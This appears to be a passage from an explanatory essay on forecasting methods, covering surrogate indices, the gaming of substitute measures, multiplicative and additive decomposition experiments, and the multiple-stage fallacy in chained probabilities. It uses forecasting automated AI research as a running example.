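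In an invented example, half of all patients have arrhythmias without the drug. Those patients have a 10% risk of death and the others 4%, for an average of 7%. The drug reduces the share with arrhythmias to 20%, so a doctor who looks only at the surrogate expects deaths to fall to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. But the drug is also toxic and adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk, so deaths rise to 8.2%. Among patients who take the drug, those with arrhythmias still have a higher risk of death (13% against 7%), so checking that correlation again would not reveal the problem.

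The paradox can arise even without a bypass. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unobserved factor may influence both the short-term and the long-term outcome. On a website, people with plenty of free time might click more this week and be more likely to stay for a year. An analyst who attributes the whole correlation to clicking will overestimate how much a change that increases clicks improves retention, and may miss that the change drives users away.

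### Surrogate indices on completed experiments

Combining many short-term outcomes makes it less likely that a treatment bypasses all of them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them using two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The other covers different people and records the same short-term outcomes along with the long-term one. The paper uses the second dataset to build a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones, and calls this prediction the *surrogate index*. It then applies the formula to everyone in the experiment and compares the average prediction for treated and untreated people. With a single short-term outcome, standardised units and a straight-line formula, the index is r × S, the shrunk forecast from the table above.

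The method requires three assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be as good as random (*unconfoundedness*), Prentice's criterion must hold for the short-term outcomes taken together (*surrogacy*), and those outcomes must predict the long-term outcome the same way in both datasets (*comparability*).

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, with 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the data from the later years and tried to estimate that figure from the early years, using a formula built from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

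| Quarters of data | Early effect at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The effect measured after six quarters was almost twice the true nine-year average, because the programme's benefits faded later. The surrogate index used six quarters of data to estimate that average almost exactly. With only one quarter of data, however, its estimate was much too low and less accurate than taking the early effect at face value.

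The close match at six quarters may be partly luck. Comparability failed a statistical test at six quarters, because people in Riverside had slightly worse long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early records and backgrounds. Without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could say only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points. They could test the assumptions only because they already had the full nine years of data for everyone. Someone who needs the method does not have the long-term outcomes of the people in the experiment, so they cannot check the assumptions against the data.

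Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested surrogate indices on nine randomised trials in developing countries that measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatments such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average, the indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations. Their estimates were more precise than estimates from the actual long-term outcomes, with standard errors 52% as large, because the indices leave out random variation in people's later lives.

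Using the index instead of the real long-term result adds gap error but reduces estimation error. If the bias were always 0.05, the index would have a lower mean squared error whenever the long-term result's standard error was above about 0.06. A simple trial with two equal groups has a standard error that large if it has fewer than about 1,200 participants. The bias surely varies between trials, which makes the index somewhat less attractive than it is in this calculation. Bernard and colleagues did not find that the bias depended on how accurately the formula predicted long-term outcomes in the dataset used to build it. An index's accuracy in predicting who will do well is therefore weak evidence that it will also estimate a treatment's effect well.

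The largest test, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 variants of the company's recommendation algorithms with the existing version. An index based on 14 days of data led to the same launch decision as the measured effect over 63 days about 95% of the time. A team using the index would have launched 65% of the variants that had a significant positive effect over 63 days, and 79% of its launches would have had such an effect. It would never have launched a variant that turned out to be significantly harmful.

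The 95% agreement is only slightly better than the roughly 90% that a rule of never launching anything would have achieved, since the three percentages together imply that only about a tenth of variants deserved to be launched. The substitute also has the advantage of overlapping with the target, because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. The job-training test has the same advantage, since the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine years. A forecaster who uses a benchmark's date to predict the date of automated research has no such overlap.

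### How often the sign is wrong

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed how well short experiments predict long-term effects. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign, and suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. But they noted that systematic public evidence is scarce.

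The known reversals often involve the quality of content. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar low-quality material for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

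Even when a substitute's answer has the right sign, its size can be far off. At Pinterest, the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The workshop participants nevertheless found that the simplest substitute, the short-run effect on the same measure, is often hard to improve on. This seems to conflict with the job-training result, where taking the early effect at face value did badly. The results probably differ because success was judged differently. The workshop participants mostly asked whether the short-run and long-run results would lead to the same decision, and the effect's sign and statistical significance may be enough to answer that. Forecasting a date also requires knowing the size of the effect.

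### When people aim at the substitute

A past correlation can also stop holding because people start trying to raise the measured quantity. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where users who are active seven days after a change also tend to be active after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise the seven-day figure without giving anyone a lasting reason to return.

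In the standardised case, suppose a forecaster correctly shrinks S by r, and then someone raises S by an amount a (in standard deviations) without changing T. If she doesn't know about the change, her forecast rises by r × a and her mean squared error becomes 1 − r² + r²a². Once a is above 1, she does worse than if she had forecast the base rate, whatever the original correlation was. A higher correlation increases the added error, because she relies more on S. At r = 0.8, raising S by two standard deviations increases her mean squared error from 0.36 to 2.92.

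AI benchmarks can have the same problem. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's, so that it solves the benchmark sooner without bringing automated research any closer. By Prentice's criterion, a benchmark is a good surrogate only if models with the same score are equally useful for research, regardless of how developers trained them.

Choosing a policy by its short-term results can fail for similar reasons. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the goal was revenue over 18 months, but a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

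Using several measures offers some protection against a misleading substitute. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who learns from informative adverts that people who click are more likely to buy. If the advertiser then switches to clickbait, clicks will rise without any more interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the shop's website would reduce the error, because clickbait raises that time less than it raises clicks. It would not remove the error, and an advertiser who began to aim at both measures might learn to raise both without increasing sales.

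### When conditions leave the observed range

The correlation between a substitute and its target can fail even if nobody is optimizing for the substitute. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Analysts learn how short-run effects develop from long experiments, and those experiments therefore include few large effects. When a new change has a very large short-run effect, analysts have to assume that the relationship they observed among small effects still holds.

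Conditions can also change in ways that the short-term measures do not record. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers historical data in which short-term results were followed by further investments that raised the long-term outcome. A formula built from those data attributes the later investments' effect to the short-term results, so it overestimates the effect of a new treatment.

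A forecast of automated AI research can fail for both reasons. Suppose a forecaster compares past models that scored between 20% and 60% on a benchmark and finds that each additional 10 points was associated with a certain gain in researchers' productivity. Those gains may have come partly from better tools that companies built around the stronger models, and a future model with a higher score will not necessarily come with better tools. At a score of 95%, each additional point might add more productivity because agents can finish whole projects, or less because people still have to decide which projects are worth doing. None of the past models scored that high, so the forecaster cannot tell from them which will happen.

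## Splitting an unknown quantity into factors

*Multiplicative decomposition* splits a target into factors that multiply to it by definition. For example, Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, suggest forecasting a country's road deaths by forecasting the miles people travel and the deaths per mile, then multiplying the two. Unlike a stand-in, which may drift away from its target, the product always equals the target, so there is no gap error and the forecast can be wrong only if a factor is wrong.

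Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked some students how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Others got six easier questions instead. With invented answers, the calculation goes like this:

| Subquestion | Answer | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| How many people lived in the US? | 200 million | 200 million people |
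| How many people were in the average family? | 4 | 50 million families |
| What share of families owned a camera? | 80% | 40 million families |
| What share of those owned a Polaroid? | 20% | 8 million families |
| How many packs did each Polaroid owner use? | 5 | 40 million packs |
| What share of the film was colour? | 75% | 30 million packs |

The true figure was 51 million, so the error ratio is 1.7. The student needs to know only a little about families and cameras, and nothing about film sales.

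### How errors combine

Errors in the factors multiply too. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two factors are both 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other is too low by the same ratio, the product is exactly right. Errors don't compound this way when estimates are added. In *additive decomposition*, a forecaster estimates segments of the target, such as a company's sales in each region, and adds them up. If every region's figure is 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high.

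Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 10, a logarithmic error of 1 means that the estimate is off by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.5 means a factor of about 3.2. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations, or spreads, of the two factors' logarithmic errors, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The spread s of the product's error is then given by

s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂

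Say direct estimates have a spread of 1.0 and each factor has a spread of 0.5.

| Correlation ρ | Spread of the product | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error falls from a factor of ten to a factor of five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of that improvement disappears, and at a correlation of 1 all of it does. Errors correlate when one misconception affects both factors. For example, someone who overestimates how rich Americans are may overestimate both how many families own a Polaroid and how much film each family buys.

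Adding factors does not automatically improve an estimate. The product of n independent factors, each with spread s, has a spread of s√n, so four factors with a spread of 0.5 give a spread of 1, no better than the direct estimate. With six factors, as in the film question, each must have a spread below about 0.41, a factor of 2.6, to beat the direct estimate.

The formula covers only scatter, but people may also share a bias, which splitting can remove. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people with no feel for very large numbers to guess too low, because a smaller number sounds more reasonable. If direct estimates are typically too low by 1.5 (a factor of 32) and have a spread of 1.0, their typical error is √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8. A product with the same spread and no bias has a typical error of 1.0.

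### Film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested 151 students at the Wharton School in three groups. Within each group, about half the students answered directly and half answered the subquestions. The table shows the range of the groups' median error ratios.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
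| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 5.1–21.1 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 9.0–103.2 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 351–831 | 148–185 |

Splitting gave a worse result in only one of 13 comparisons, and a significantly better one in nine. It made almost no difference for the number of families, which the students knew quite well. It helped with the postcards, but the typical student was still off by a factor of more than 100, probably because nobody could guess how many cards the average participant had written.

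How much splitting helped depended on how good the direct guesses were. On the three hardest questions, the direct guesses were best in the group that had to spend the full 15 minutes on the test. Thinking for longer may give some of the same benefit as splitting, although that group also had slightly different wording and saw the questions in reverse order.

The students were given the subquestions. *Structuring knowledge retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) compared five levels of help on 16 similar questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ. The most-helped group got all the parts and instructions for combining them. Another group got the parts but had to decide how to combine them, two groups had to list relevant factors themselves, and the last got no help. Estimates were generally more accurate and closer to one another when people had more help, but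 a forecaster usually has to design the split herself.

There is little evidence on how well people devise their own splits. In the 1975 study, 11 students who did so performed worse on both of their questions than 11 who were given a split, but not significantly. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) found that people could learn to construct complete and useful splits for checking a number, but that wrong facts about a component could seriously bias the result.

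### When splitting makes the estimate worse

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps mainly with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain. They first sorted the questions from the two earlier studies.

| Study | Kind of quantity | Questions | Direct error ratio | Split error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Up to seven digits, people roughly agree | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
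| 1988 | More than seven digits, people disagree | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | Seven digits | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1975 | More than seven digits, people uncertain | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

The result fits their hypothesis, but they chose the cut-offs after seeing these data, and five of the 16 questions from 1988 fell into neither group. For their own experiment, they moved the boundary so that seven-digit numbers counted as large. Under that boundary, the one seven-digit question from 1975, about dropouts, would have changed category.

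The new experiment had 10 questions and 280 participants. MacGregor and Armstrong recruited the participants through a student newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions. They report 1,078 estimates in total. The error ratios below are geometric means, which average the logarithms so that a few wild guesses do not dominate.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
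| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
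| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting improved the estimates of five of the six large quantities. Dividing the error ratio without splitting by the error ratio with splitting gives a median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement as roughly 20-fold, but their figure is the median *difference* between the two ratios (19.78). Only the results for area, accidents and wheat were individually significant.

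For the four small quantities, splitting raised the median error ratio by 4.58, or by a factor of about 1.5. The effect was significant for only two of them. Splitting made estimates much worse for the immigrants question and better for the coin question. The experiment can't show how large a quantity must be before splitting starts to help, because it had no questions with answers between 4,004 and 3.5 million.

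For the number of car accidents, the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million. The middle half of the split estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. This range is wider but includes the true value, so the whole gain from splitting came from removing a bias toward low guesses. The reported error ratio of 1.86 is too low to fit these figures, which imply at least 2.5. The true improvement was therefore smaller than the table suggests, though probably still large.

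Direct guesses at the number of Argentine immigrants were already reasonable, and the middle half of them ran from 2,000 to 20,000. The middle half of the split estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people disagreed about each factor as much as about the target itself. In each case the upper quartile was ten times the lower, a range of 1.00 in base-10 logarithms. Two such factors would combine to a range of about 1.41 if their errors were independent, and 2.00 if they were perfectly correlated. The actual range was 2.14. The split also required people to estimate the US population, although the method is meant to avoid huge numbers and the target was only a few thousand people. Their median estimate of the population was off by a factor of almost two.

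Splitting may simply push estimates upwards. In MacGregor and Armstrong's data, the lower and upper quartiles were both higher for the split estimates on eight of the ten questions. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, found the same tendency with almanac quantities, where direct guesses tended to be too low and split estimates too high. Splitting did not significantly change overall accuracy, whether the researchers or the participants had designed the split. Raising an estimate helps when the direct guess is far too low, as with the accidents, but introduces error when the guess was already about right.

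### Deciding whether to split

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend that a forecaster first check that people are uncertain about the target, then ask 20 people the question. If the highest quarter of their answers average seven digits or more, the forecaster should try splitting the target into factors and keep whichever method produces closer agreement.

For the car accidents, the last step would have wrongly chosen the direct guesses because they agreed more closely, with a range of 1.18 in logarithms against 1.72 for the split estimates. The direct guesses were off by a factor of 93. Estimates can agree closely and still share a bias. Confidence is no better a guide to accuracy. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. For people who split the question, the figures were 33% and 9%.

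MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), advises splitting only when the forecaster can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also gives unfamiliar units as a reason to split, and recommends combining estimates from several people and, where possible, from several different splits. If two estimates each have a spread of 0.71 and their errors are independent, averaging their logarithms reduces the spread to 0.50. The reduction is smaller if both splits start from the same wrong population figure.

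Two summaries of that chapter give different figures but probably describe the same three experiments, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, cite three experiments on 31 problems, in which splitting reduced error by 36%, 50% and 67%. Green and colleagues had earlier reported a 42% reduction in 15 tests under high uncertainty. The studies from 1975, 1988 and 1994 contain 5, 16 and 10 questions, 31 in total, and MacGregor and Armstrong classed 15 of those as large and uncertain.

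### Sums, levels and trends

Research on additive splitting uses more realistic forecasts. Armstrong, Green and Graefe describe a study of US air travel in which adding up separate forecasts for 179 airports produced roughly half the error of forecasting the national total directly. In another study, teams of experts forecast how long projects would take, and the seven teams that added up the parts had errors 49% smaller than teams that forecast the whole directly. Two teams that recalled the details of similar past projects had errors 54% smaller than those of the teams that added up parts. The number of teams is very small, but the result suggests that a good base rate can help more than a detailed plan.

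The review found that additive or multiplicative splitting reduced error by an average of 35% across nine papers that measured its benefit. It averages all the comparisons within a paper before averaging across papers, so a method that helps with large quantities but hurts with small ones can look helpful for both.

A forecaster can also split a series into *level* and *change*, by estimating the quantity's current value and then adding a forecast of how much it will change. This makes sense because even the current value is often uncertain. The review cites a finding that about 20% of the error in forecasts of next year's US national product came from errors in estimating the current year's.

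In *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, Tessier and Armstrong (2015) tried this on the sales of American hotels and motels. In 1968 the Department of Commerce estimated that year's sales at $7.3 billion, but by 1971 it had lowered this to $6.5 billion. From 1965 to 1970, its first estimates differed from the final ones by 10.5% on average. Tessier and Armstrong averaged each first estimate with one from a statistical model that used company profits, travel, room rates and aircraft speed. This reduced the average error to 4.4%.

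They then made 28 forecasts, up to seven years ahead, with each of two models of change. Starting from the better levels reduced the average error from 15.4% to 11.0% with one model and from 11.2% to 6.2% with the other.

In each test, however, both sets of forecasts combined a starting level with the change predicted by the same model, and only the level differed. The study therefore measures the value of knowing the present level better, not the value of splitting itself. Splitting did help indirectly, because someone who treats the level as a separate question is more likely to look for a better estimate of it. The 28 forecasts also overlap and come from one industry over a few years. With the first model, the improvement was large one year ahead (from 15.9% to 7.2%) but had disappeared at four years, while with the second model it lasted.

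People who forecast by eye can benefit from a similar split. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a program from 1990 that made users identify the trend and the seasonal pattern in a series before forecasting it. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured ones and about as accurate as statistical methods.

### From almanac facts to forecasts

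Most of the evidence for multiplicative splitting comes from people guessing facts that anyone could look up, so their errors came entirely from ignorance. A forecaster also faces events that nobody can know in advance, and splitting does not remove that uncertainty. In the earlier example, splitting with independent errors reduced the spread by 29%, from 1.0 to 0.71. If unpredictable events add an independent spread of 1.0 to both methods, the total spread is 1.41 without splitting and 1.22 with it, a reduction of only 13%.

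In another respect the experiments probably understate the benefit, because participants had to guess numbers that a real forecaster would look up. If a forecaster looks up one of two factors, that factor has almost no error, and the product is about as uncertain as the other factor. People would have done better on the Argentine immigrants question if they had known the US population, though they would still have had to guess the rest.

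*Decomposition by Causal Forces* comes closer to real forecasting because it tests decomposition on 12 annual series, including car and airline accidents. It recommends splitting the target when different forces push it in opposite directions and the forecaster can separate them. Armstrong, Green and Graefe estimate that this kind of split reduces error by 64%, based on a single paper.

The road-deaths example shows where such a gain could come from. If miles travelled grow by 5% a year and deaths per mile fall by 3%, total deaths grow by about 1.9%. As long as both trends continue, extrapolating the total gives the same forecast as extrapolating the factors and multiplying. But if the forecaster has reason to think that traffic growth will slow to 2%, the split lets her use that knowledge to predict that deaths will start to fall by about 1% a year. If she extrapolated only the past trend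 in deaths, she would predict a rise.

A forecaster may also know the whole quantity better than its factors. Somebody who remembers that there have been about 40 US presidents would gain nothing by dividing the years since the first inauguration by a guess at the average length of a presidency. A company's sales manager may have a good sense of next year's sales without having thought about the size of the market.

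The equation can also be wrong. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, warn that a decomposition's structure may emphasise false assumptions about causes. This is rarely a problem with almanac questions, because the total number of film packs is, by definition, the number per owner times the number of owners. But a forecaster who derives the date of automated AI research from computing power does face this problem, since automation may also depend on an idea that researchers don't yet have.

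MacGregor and Armstrong's rule about seven digits does not apply to dates either. Their largest gains came from correcting direct guesses that were off by factors of 30 to 90. A direct guess of ten years for something that takes five or thirty is off by a factor of only two or three, so splitting has much less error to correct, and errors in the factors can more easily outweigh the gain. The computing power that a future AI system will need is a much better candidate for splitting because it is an enormous number in an unfamiliar unit.

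## Splitting an event into a chain of conditions

Forecasters can multiply probabilities as well as quantities. Suppose a team must win three matches to take a knockout cup. Its chance of taking the cup is its chance of winning the first match, times its chance of winning the second given that it won the first, times its chance of winning the third given that it won the other two. In general, if the target T happens exactly when the steps A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on all happen, the *chain rule* of probability gives

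P(T) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

With chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the team takes the cup 28% of the time.

The rule always holds if two requirements are met, but both are easy to miss. First, every step must be necessary for the target. If the target can also happen without one of them, the product is the probability of only one route, which is lower than the probability of the target. Second, each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A team that has just knocked out two strong opponents is probably better than people thought, so its chance of winning the final is higher than most people would have guessed before the tournament.

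A forecaster with coherent beliefs gets the same answer from the chain as from a direct forecast. Whether the chain helps therefore depends on how people misjudge the steps.

### How small errors compound

Suppose every step truly has a probability of 0.9 and a forecaster judges each to be 0.8.

| Number of steps | True probability of all | Judged probability of all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
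| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Estimating a probability as 0.8 instead of 0.9 is a small mistake for a single event, but repeating it at each of ten steps in a chain makes the final probability too low by a factor of about three.

In a long chain, random errors distort the result much less than errors in the same direction, because random errors partly cancel. If each of the ten judgements is typically off by 0.05 and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 0.06. If all ten are 0.05 too low, the product is 0.20 instead of 0.35.

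### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, thinks people who use such chains nearly always arrive at a probability that is too low. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". The Arbital wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his argument with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

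By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put his chance at 75%. He won the nomination.

Yudkowsky's main criticism is that Silver did not condition enough on Trump having passed the earlier stages. Silver probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 facing the later stages, rather than a candidate who had already won four times. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Say there is a 90% chance that a candidate is weak, with a 0.4 chance of passing any stage, and a 10% chance that he is strong, with a 0.9 chance. Judged from the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.45. A forecaster who uses 0.45 for all six stages gets 0.8%. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong, so the correct chances are 0.45, 0.50, 0.58, 0.68,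 0.77 and 0.83, which multiply to 5.7%, about seven times the forecaster's answer.

A forecaster who knows the rule may still fail to follow it. In this example, the forecaster has to imagine four victories and, as a result, raise the chance that the candidate is strong from 10% to 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

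He also thinks people forget alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth.

Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid probabilities near 1. Ten steps have to average about 99% each to give a total of 90%. Someone who refuses to go above 95% on any step cannot get past about 60% for all ten, however likely the target is. Arbital warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because 99% looks to them like a beginner's mistake. A sceptic who wants a low number can also keep adding stages.

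Silver's forecast is better evidence that he estimated conditional probabilities poorly than that his final number was bad. If he was right about the first four stages, replacing his combined probability for the last two with the market's 75% only raises his forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. Trump's win would still have been a big surprise, and one surprise is not enough to show whether 4.7% was too low.

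### The case for listing the steps

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen at death is later revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. He had considered an alternative route, reviving the body instead of scanning the brain and running it as software, and put its chance below 0.1%. He adds that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He accepts that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure.

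Kaufman argues that listing the steps protects against the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own plans. People who don't list them can easily make the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky describes and overestimate the chance of success. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes Tversky and Kahneman's observation that a nuclear reactor or a human body fails if any essential component does, so failure can be likely even when each component is very reliable. A project with 20 steps, each 95% likely to go well, has only a 36% chance of going entirely to plan.

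Vivid stories make this worse. In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. "A laboratory discovers a new training method, its models start improving themselves, and AI research is automated by 2030" may sound more convincing than "AI research is automated by 2030", but it cannot be more likely. Writing out the three claims and giving each a probability makes the problem obvious.

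Kaufman's best evidence comes from conversion funnels. A website can estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who click on a product, the share of those who put it in the basket, and the share of those who then pay. He reports that this works much better than estimating the overall share directly, though he gives no figures. The company measures each rate only among people who reached that step, so the rates are already conditional, which is an advantage most forecasts lack. A forecaster of something unprecedented has no such data and has to estimate the conditional probabilities herself.

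### Listing the ways something could happen

Splitting the target into alternative routes has the opposite effect from splitting it into necessary steps, and tends to push the judged probability up. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is

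s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming specific possibilities usually increases support, because it reminds people of things they had not considered. Suppose "the chief executive leaves this year" has a support of 2 and "she stays" has a support of 8, so people give her departure a 20% chance. If the question lists resignation, dismissal and illness separately, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, support for her leaving totals 3 and the judged probability rises to 27%, even though nobody has learned anything new about her.

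In *Expert Political Judgment*, the political scientist Philip Tetlock reports the same effect among experts. After they worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, the probabilities they gave tended to add up to more than 1. The open-minded experts he calls foxes were generally better forecasters than the single-minded ones he calls hedgehogs, but they were more prone to this effect, probably because they found it easier to take each scenario seriously.

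A related bias comes from how many options the question lists. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) shows that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for every listed event. Suppose the evidence supports 10% for some event, and people give the evidence three quarters of the weight and the equal share one quarter. If the only options are that the event happens or doesn't, they say 20%. If the question splits the event into four routes but not "doesn't happen", they give the event 27.5% in total. If it instead splits "doesn't happen" into four, they give the event 12.5%.

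The same bias would explain Yudkowsky's point about probabilities near 1. Each step in a chain either happens or doesn't, so the equal share is 0.5. With the same weights, a forecaster who should say 0.9 says 0.8, which is the mistake in the table of compounding errors. For unlikely steps, the bias raises the estimate instead. Three steps that each have a true chance of 0.3 multiply to 2.7%, but the judged chances of 0.35 multiply to 4.3%. The bias therefore lowers a chain's estimate only when most of the steps are more likely than not.

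Each necessary step is also a point where the target could fail, so by support theory, reading a list of steps should make failure seem more likely, even before the reader multiplies any probabilities. One safeguard is to estimate the target's probability twice, once from the steps it needs and once from the routes by which it could happen. If the answers are 5% and 40%, the forecaster knows that the way she split the question is affecting her estimates.

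### Experiments on probabilities

Most experiments on decomposition have used quantities such as car accidents or film sales. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested it on probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by *conditioned assessment*. This method calculates the probability of the target T from the probability of a related event S and the probabilities of T with and without S, as in the earlier example of the benchmark and automated AI research. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule like the Brier score. Conditioned answers were more consistent and more accurate than direct ones. Kleinmuntz and colleagues think the calculation averages out random errors and moderates overly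 extreme answers.

This is good evidence for conditioning on a related event, but a chain of necessary steps works differently. Conditioned assessment takes a weighted average, so the result always lies between the two conditional probabilities. Someone whose first estimate is 95% might say 95% if S is true and 60% if it is false. With a 70% chance of S, her estimate falls to 84.5%. A chain multiplies probabilities, so the result can never be higher than the lowest one, and each uncertain step moves it closer to zero. If conditioned assessment succeeds because it makes answers less extreme, a long chain may have the opposite effect.

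Random error also depends on how the event is split. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for this error in terms of the characteristics of the component judgements. Forecasters can use the formula to check whether a particular split is likely to be more consistent than a direct answer.

*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (Andradottir and Bier, 1997) models how many conditions a forecaster should use. In the model, a forecaster estimates an unknown quantity separately for each of several possible events, then averages the estimates, weighted by how likely each event is. Earlier analyses had assumed that she estimates each case equally well however many there are, but a forecaster knows less about narrow cases than broad ones. In a simple version of the calculation, with n equally likely events,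 known weights and independent errors of variance v in each estimate, the average has a variance of v/n. If v stays constant as n grows, adding events always improves the forecast. If v grows in proportion to n, splitting gains nothing, and if it grows faster, splitting makes the forecast worse.

When Andradottir and Bier let the quality of the estimates vary with the number of events, they find that splitting never helps in some situations, always helps in others, and in others helps only near the best number of events. They have no data on which of these situations is most common.

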